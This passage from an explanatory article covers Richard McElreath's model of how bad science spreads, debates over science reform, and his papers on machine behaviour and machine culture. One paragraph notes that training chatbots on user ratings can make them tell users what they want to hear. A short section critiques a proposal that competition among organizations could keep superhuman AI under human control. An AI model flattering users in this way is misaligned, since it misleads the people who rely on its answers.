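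To find out why, they used a simpler version of the model, with equal numbers of careful and careless laboratories and no evolution. With enough replication, the careful laboratories could do better on average, but the highest scores belonged to careless ones that weren't caught. When a few top performers train most of the next generation, those lucky laboratories matter more than the average.

One of the 2016 results was wrong. Smaldino and McElreath had reported that when laboratories could evolve their own replication rates, starting from 1 percent, the average rose slowly to about 8 percent. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, describe how an independent programmer rebuilt the model from its written description. Smaldino and McElreath joined the project later, to discuss the results. The rebuilt model reproduced four of the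 five figures. The fifth was wrong because the original program always used the starting replication rate, whatever rate a laboratory had inherited, so replicating more or less often had no effect on a laboratory's success.

In the corrected model, the replication rate rose until nearly every study was a replication, after about 730,000 steps, and then fell. The payoffs explain most of this. A replication always earned half a point. A new study earned a full point only if it produced a publishable result, and at the starting level of effort the chance of that was 12.5 percent. Laboratories therefore did better by replicating, and better still by doing it quickly and carelessly. As effort fell, more new ideas tested positive, and eventually new studies earned more on average than replications.

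Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a formal correction and said that the paper's conclusions were unaffected. The main conclusion does hold, since effort still collapsed. But the explanation changed, because replication failed to stop the decline and, for a time, selection favoured careless replication.

### Does the model assume too much?

The main objection to the model is that its assumptions make the outcome look more inevitable than it is. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens called two of them pessimistic, though realistic: that negative results bring little or no reward, and that peer reviewers never stop a false finding. The original model also makes publications the only route to success, although Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged in 2016 that many hiring committees try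 to judge quality, and that there is still plenty of good science. Their model shows what happens if publication counts dominate careers, but not how much they do in any particular field.

They argued that their conclusion holds if either negative results are harder to publish or lower effort produces more papers. With only the second condition, the pressure towards carelessness would be much weaker. According to the formulas, if journals published every result and valued them all equally, the least careful laboratory in the table would publish 1.6 times as many papers as the most careful one, instead of almost nine times as many.

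Another limitation of the model is that the share of true ideas is fixed at one in ten, so a laboratory cannot gain by thinking harder about which ideas to test. The omission is surprising for McElreath, who teaches that research should begin with theory.

The 2019 model added research grants. Smaldino and colleagues compared several ways of awarding them, including a lottery open only to laboratories whose false-positive rate was below a threshold. This lottery kept false findings low, especially when journals also published more negative results and peer review improved. Without funding that rewarded rigour, these changes to publishing still reduced false findings in the literature but did less to change how laboratories worked. The lottery depends on funders recognizing rigorous laboratories, which Smaldino and colleagues admitted is difficult.

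The statistician Adrian Barnett and colleagues added random audits to Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 model. Auditing about 2 percent of papers reduced false positives from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers, as Pacific Standard reported in *Can Auditing Scientific Research Help Fix Its Reproducibility Crisis?* In the model, auditors closed laboratories with many false positives, and surviving laboratories connected to them became more careful out of fear. The original model had left out such deliberate responses to incentives. Auditing at this rate would cost an estimated $15.9 million a year for papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Brian Nosek, executive director of the Center for Open Science, noted that audits work in other professions but warned that weak ones could make incentives worse.

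### Is open science enough?

The open science movement asks researchers to share their papers, data and code, and to preregister studies by recording their plans in advance. In May 2025 the US government borrowed some of the movement's language for a memorandum on "Restoring Gold Standard Science". Many researchers feared that political appointees would use the memorandum to interfere with their work. McElreath had a different complaint. In a blog post that July, *Which Kind of Science Reform* (2025), he argued that nobody knows how to achieve the memorandum's goals and that there is no broad agreement that achieving them would fix research.

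He does not think that open data, open code or preregistration will do much by itself to make research reliable, and writes that "preregistered junk is still junk". He thinks the biggest problem is that many researchers have little training in managing data and cannot justify their analyses. One of his examples is researchers using criteria designed for prediction to support claims about causes. The misleading association between Waffle Houses and divorce in his textbook shows why this goes wrong. Anyone with the data and code could reproduce it exactly, and a researcher could have preregistered the analysis.

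McElreath also thinks that openness can do harm. If a faulty method produces exciting results, sharing the code makes the method easier to copy. He describes this as the natural selection of bad science with faster transmission. He adds that reform is difficult because so much has to change at once. Students who learn to do better research may end up leaving academia if nobody rewards them for it. He wants senior academics to talk about these problems more openly, and thinks that agreeing on principles matters more at present than promoting particular practices.

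Daniel Lakens, a reform advocate, points out that scientists changed how they work after the crisis of the 2010s, whereas little changed after social psychologists declared a crisis in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Why I don't expect to be convinced by evidence*, he doubts that any data will persuade him that the recent changes have made science better, though he does not see this as a problem. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who wrote *Bayesian Workflow* with McElreath, also defended the movement in *Why I continue to support the science reform movement despite its flaws* (2023). Replying to a critic who had complained to him that the movement was narrow and conformist, Gelman said that its core had, if anything, been forced into too many compromises.

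Some evidence also suggests that particular reforms work. With a registered report, a journal reviews the research plan and commits to publishing the study whatever the results. Smaldino and colleagues cite a study in which such papers reported negative results far more often than the rest of the literature. Registered reports therefore address one of the main causes of decline in the 2016 model. McElreath has reason to welcome them, since he and Smaldino showed in 2015 that publishing negative results makes the literature much more informative.

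McElreath accepts that openness helps people find errors, and claims only that it does not prevent them. The error in the 2016 paper supports both points. Kohrt and colleagues used the published code to trace the discrepancy to its source. But the code had been public for years, and finding the mistake took somebody willing to rebuild the whole model. Kohrt and colleagues doubted that an ordinary code review would have caught it.

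He has support from within the reform movement. Marcus Munafò, lead author of a 2017 manifesto for reproducible science, has become more pessimistic. Munafò and Davey Smith write in *Is scientific reform an unwinnable arms race?* (2026) that better scientific methods should lead to more robust evidence, but have in practice led to more poor-quality studies.

### Criticism of his own field

McElreath has criticized the field of cultural evolution just as harshly. In April 2023 he returned to UCLA to give a talk called "The Problem with Cultural Evolution". In the abstract, McElreath (2023) described parts of the field as an "undisciplined bandwagon" with vague theories or none at all. He wrote that links between theory and evidence were often "more metaphorical than logical", and that some of the most prominent research was exaggerated storytelling based on illogical and opaque data analysis.

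He still saw tremendous potential in the field for studying animal and human societies, if researchers put more effort into self-criticism and rigour. The abstract names no studies, so it doesn't show which prominent work he meant. His own Usangu study does fairly well by these standards because he tied the interviews to an explicit model.

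## How did he come to co-author papers on AI, and what do they say?

Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist who studies how intelligent machines affect people, led the collaborations behind McElreath's two papers on AI. "Machine behaviour" appeared in *Nature* in 2019 with 23 authors, and "Machine culture" appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 with 15. Both papers use ideas from evolutionary biology to review existing research and propose what to study next, and neither reports new data.

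### McElreath's part in the two papers

McElreath does not seem to have published an account of how he joined either collaboration, but two links to Rahwan are documented. One is the Max Planck Society, where both men had posts by 2019. McElreath had also been a postdoctoral researcher in 2001–2002 at its Institute for Human Development in Berlin, long before Rahwan's Center for Humans and Machines was set up there. The other link is Joseph Henrich, McElreath's collaborator since graduate school and a co-author of "Machine culture". Henrich had already worked with Rahwan on the Moral Machine experiment (2018), which asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Rahwan probably wanted a specialist in cultural evolution and found one through these connections, but this is an inference.

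McElreath had a small role in *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which lists each author's contribution at the end. Rahwan conceived the paper with Levin Brinkmann, a researcher at his centre, and the two prepared the manuscript with five others. McElreath was one of eight authors who reviewed, commented on or revised it. The 15 authors had the language model GPT-4 write the conclusion from a summary.

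*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) gives less detail about who contributed what. A note on the accepted manuscript states only that Rahwan, Manuel Cebrian and Nick Obradovich contributed equally. McElreath put his name to the arguments in both papers, but there is no evidence that any particular argument began with him.

### Four questions about a driverless car

In 2019 the people who studied an AI system were mostly the people who had built it, and they mainly measured how well it did its job. Rahwan and his co-authors wanted scientists to study AI systems as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in different environments. Companies often keep their code secret, and even people who can read it may not be able to predict what the system will do. The authors also pointed out that engineers rarely learn experimental methods, sampling or how to infer causes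 from observational data, the last of which McElreath teaches.

They organized the new field around four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding the study of animal behaviour. A bird's song, for example, depends both on what the bird learned when young and on the history of its species, and a full explanation needs both. Here are the four questions applied to a driverless car that overtakes another vehicle:

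| Question | What it asks | Possible answer for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What produces the behaviour now? | The software chooses the manoeuvre, within the limits of the sensors and steering. |
| Development | How did this machine acquire it? | Engineers wrote the software, chose its training data and sent upgrades after the sale. |
| Function | Why does it persist? | Buyers want a quick, safe journey, so manufacturers keep behaviour that sells. |
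| Evolution | What history shaped it? | Developers reused older code for detecting objects, along with the assumptions in it. |

The 2019 paper adds most on function and evolution, because computer scientists had already made most progress on mechanism and development. While an animal's behaviour spreads if it helps the animal reproduce, a machine's behaviour spreads if it helps the organization that uses it, because developers then copy it. For instance, programmers of trading software take successful strategies with them when they change employers, and rivals reconstruct strategies by watching the market.

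Such success can be harmful. A social media site that maximizes the time people spend on it may deepen political divisions, but a site that does not may lose to competitors and close. Smaldino and McElreath's model of bad science works the same way, with publications in place of users' attention.

History can explain traits that present usefulness cannot. The human hand has its bone structure because it evolved from a fish's fin. Early decisions about microprocessors still constrain computers, and the tradition of building neural networks makes some new algorithms easier to develop than others. A program may attend to a certain feature of its input mainly because that feature mattered in an earlier, successful application.

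Rahwan and colleagues also explain where the comparison with animals fails. Most animals inherit their genes from two parents in a single event, but a developer can deliberately combine code from many sources. A manufacturer can send one change to millions of cars in a software update, whereas a mutation would need many generations to spread that far in an animal population. Institutions also control what machines can inherit. For example, car companies may share software and training data that improve safety, while patents and privacy laws prevent other kinds of copying.

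The authors warn against treating machines as animals or people. AI systems may have forms of intelligence unlike those of any living thing, and researchers can take them apart and modify them far more easily than living things. Studying a machine's behaviour also does not make the machine morally responsible for it. It is useful to know how dogs behave, but if a dog bites a passer-by, the owner is responsible. In the same way, people are responsible for the harm done by machines they deploy.

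In a passage that anticipates the later paper, Rahwan and his co-authors expected people and machines to learn from each other, which could change how knowledge accumulates over generations. They wrote that this would affect human and machine "culture", with the word in quotation marks.

### How machines could change culture

"Machine Culture" (2023), which McElreath wrote with Brinkmann and others, defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. It argues that AI is changing the variation, transmission and selection of culture at the same time. It compares this to Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder brought new kinds of warfare, printing changed how ideas spread, and scholars came to favour classical ideas over others.

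Their main example of new variation is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. The program calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

Professional Go players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to make moves unlike both AlphaGo's and those of earlier players, so they were not just copying the program. The timing is strong evidence of machine influence, although the researchers measured decision quality with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, which may have scored moves in its own style too highly.

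The 2023 paper contrasts AlphaGo with language models, which mainly learned to reproduce human culture. The contrast is now less sharp because developers also train language models by trial and error.

Chatbots are the main example of how AI changes transmission. A chatbot can preserve information like a book and answer questions about it like a teacher. People have used language models to help revive endangered languages. But the models represent a community poorly when there is little text from it to train on. If members of such a community use a chatbot to edit their writing, features of their language may disappear.

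Brinkmann and colleagues also suggest that scientists may pass on fewer theories. A theory compresses data into something a person can learn, but a program like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can learn from the data directly. They still think theories may matter for human understanding. McElreath would presumably insist on this, since he teaches researchers to start from an account of what produced their data.

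Recommender systems affect selection by choosing what people see and whom they learn from. If two customers like the same films and music, a website may recommend a book that one liked to the other. Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow mostly benefited users who were already popular. People also select machines by rating chatbots' answers. Developers use the ratings in training, which can make a chatbot more likely to say what its users want to hear.

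Another risk is model collapse, in which what models produce narrows to a few types as developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models. Human groups can avoid a similar loss of variety when their members conform to local habits, the process McElreath went to Usangu to study.

"Machine culture" presents its predictions as tentative conjectures, and several of the predictions allow opposite outcomes. For instance, AI may amplify existing biases or reduce them, and it may help human creators or crowd them out. The framework is therefore more useful for choosing what to study than for predicting what will happen. In April 2023, a few months before the group submitted the paper, McElreath had complained that theory and evidence in cultural evolution were often linked only by metaphor. The paper has no formal model that would answer this complaint.

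### Can competition between organizations keep people safe?

Near the end of the paper, Brinkmann and his co-authors discuss the possibility that AI far more capable than people could threaten humanity's survival. They note that experts disagree about how great the risk is and when it might arise, and they propose cultural evolution as a way to think about managing it. Companies, universities, cities and states already compete, and selection acts on them as groups. In principle, it could also act on organizations that use AI, and eventually superhuman AI. Brinkmann and his co-authors suggest that people could engineer this process so that humans survive and keep control of their future.

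This passage is only a paragraph long, and it leaves the hardest part unresolved. Selection favours whatever helps an organization last and grow, which need not include keeping people in charge. The social media example from 2019 shows that competition can reward harm. Selection also works by letting some organizations fail, which does not help if one failure could kill everybody. Somebody would have to set the terms of the competition in advance, and the authors do not say who or how.

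### Do people keep what machines discover?

Rahwan's centre has since tested parts of the framework in an experiment and a mathematical model. McElreath is not an author of either study.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether people would keep using a strategy that a machine had found. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2026 (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution*, August 2026). The design resembles the "laboratory microsocieties" that McElreath had studied at Davis.

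The researchers divided 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations were entirely human. In the other half, the first generation had five people and three AI agents, and later generations had only people. Players made ten moves through a network, winning or losing points with each move. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach moves worth 400 points each, which goes against people's tendency to avoid losses. In the first generation, people practised on six networks in five minutes, while the AI agents practised on 1,000.

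Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Players knew that some of the others might be machines, but not which ones.

Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90 percent of the first learners chose to copy a machine, and the strategy survived to the end in nine of the 15 populations. The mixed populations' lead over the human-only ones shrank with repeated copying, from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last. About 30 to 50 percent of the learners in each generation could describe the strategy in words. They also had to apply it to new networks, so they had learned more than a sequence of moves.

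This is good evidence that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but it does not show how often they will. The researchers designed the task so that the strategy would be hard to find, possible to learn and visibly better than the alternatives. In a computer simulation, the machines' lasting benefit disappeared when learners copied at random instead of choosing the most successful player. Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear whose method is best. Some discoveries are also too hard to learn. The researchers cite AlphaFold, whose predictions had not given scientists new intuitions about proteins.

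### A model of cultural collapse

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models a more worrying possibility, "cultural collapse", in which people rely on AI so heavily that they produce less of the variety that progress depends on.

They extended Henrich's 2004 model, in which everybody tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. Learners typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary by an amount that depends on β. In a large enough group with enough variation, a few learners surpass the person they copied, and the next generation copies them.

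Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both learning errors and variation. In one comparison, people who use AI as a complement ask it for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, which reduces learning errors by 20 percent and variation by 5 percent. People who use it as a substitute let it do most of the work, which halves both.

Suppose, for example, that a group has 1,000 members, α is 5 and β is 1 without AI, and everybody can find the most skilled person. Under the model's probability distribution, the average learner's skill differs from the previous best by about 0.58β − α, and the best learner's differs by about 7.5β − α on average.

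| Everybody's use of AI | Average learner compared with previous best | Best learner compared with previous best |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

The average learner does best by using AI as a substitute, but a group that does so improves only 40 percent as fast as one that uses it as a complement. In the researchers' simulation, those using AI as a substitute were ahead at first, but those using it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations.

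People in the model also copy one another's way of using AI. When anyone could copy anyone else, substitution took over. The researchers then divided the population into three groups whose members interacted mostly with each other. This gave people who used AI as a complement time to pull ahead, and the other groups copied them. In one simulation, it was enough for 85 percent of interactions to be within groups, but another set of runs required more than 90 percent. This part of the model follows a 2003 paper by McElreath and colleagues on how people come to coordinate their behaviour.

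These results support the idea in "Machine culture" that selection among groups could favour better uses of AI, but only if the groups are fairly isolated. Companies that constantly hire each other's staff and buy the same software may not be isolated enough. The authors acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support and that researchers have often cited Henrich's model without testing it directly. They also left out the possibility that AI could speed up learning enough to make up for the lost variety.

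### Are chatbots agents or a kind of library?

Some researchers object to treating AI systems as participants in culture. In a blog post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) describes large language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". He compares them to writing, printing and sound recording, which changed how people pass information to one another. If he is right, someone who learns from a chatbot is learning from the people who wrote its training data, and talk of machine behaviour may distract from those people.

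Brinkmann and colleagues partly allow for this objection by treating machines as both products of culture and contributors to it. The objection is strongest for a chatbot that repeats what people have written. It is much weaker for AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, and for the agents in the network experiment, which found their strategy by trial and error.

Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, draw on both views and raise a further difficulty. Researchers now measure culture with the same kind of technology that companies use to build chatbots, and the chatbots change the culture being measured. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that predictions about culture therefore get worse as measurements get better, and compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. The comparison is loose, but the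 problem is real, and "Machine culture" had already listed separating the influence of algorithms from other influences as a major unsolved challenge.

### What has McElreath said about AI in his own name?

McElreath does not seem to have published another paper on AI between 2024 and 2026, or to have set out his views on it in a post, talk or course. The nearest thing is the story of the golem in his statistics textbook. According to *The Golem of Prague*, part of an online companion to the book, his version ends with the rabbi destroying the golem because its great power and clumsiness had led to innocent deaths. McElreath then compares scientific models to "a golem or a modern robot", but he is writing about statistical models, not AI.
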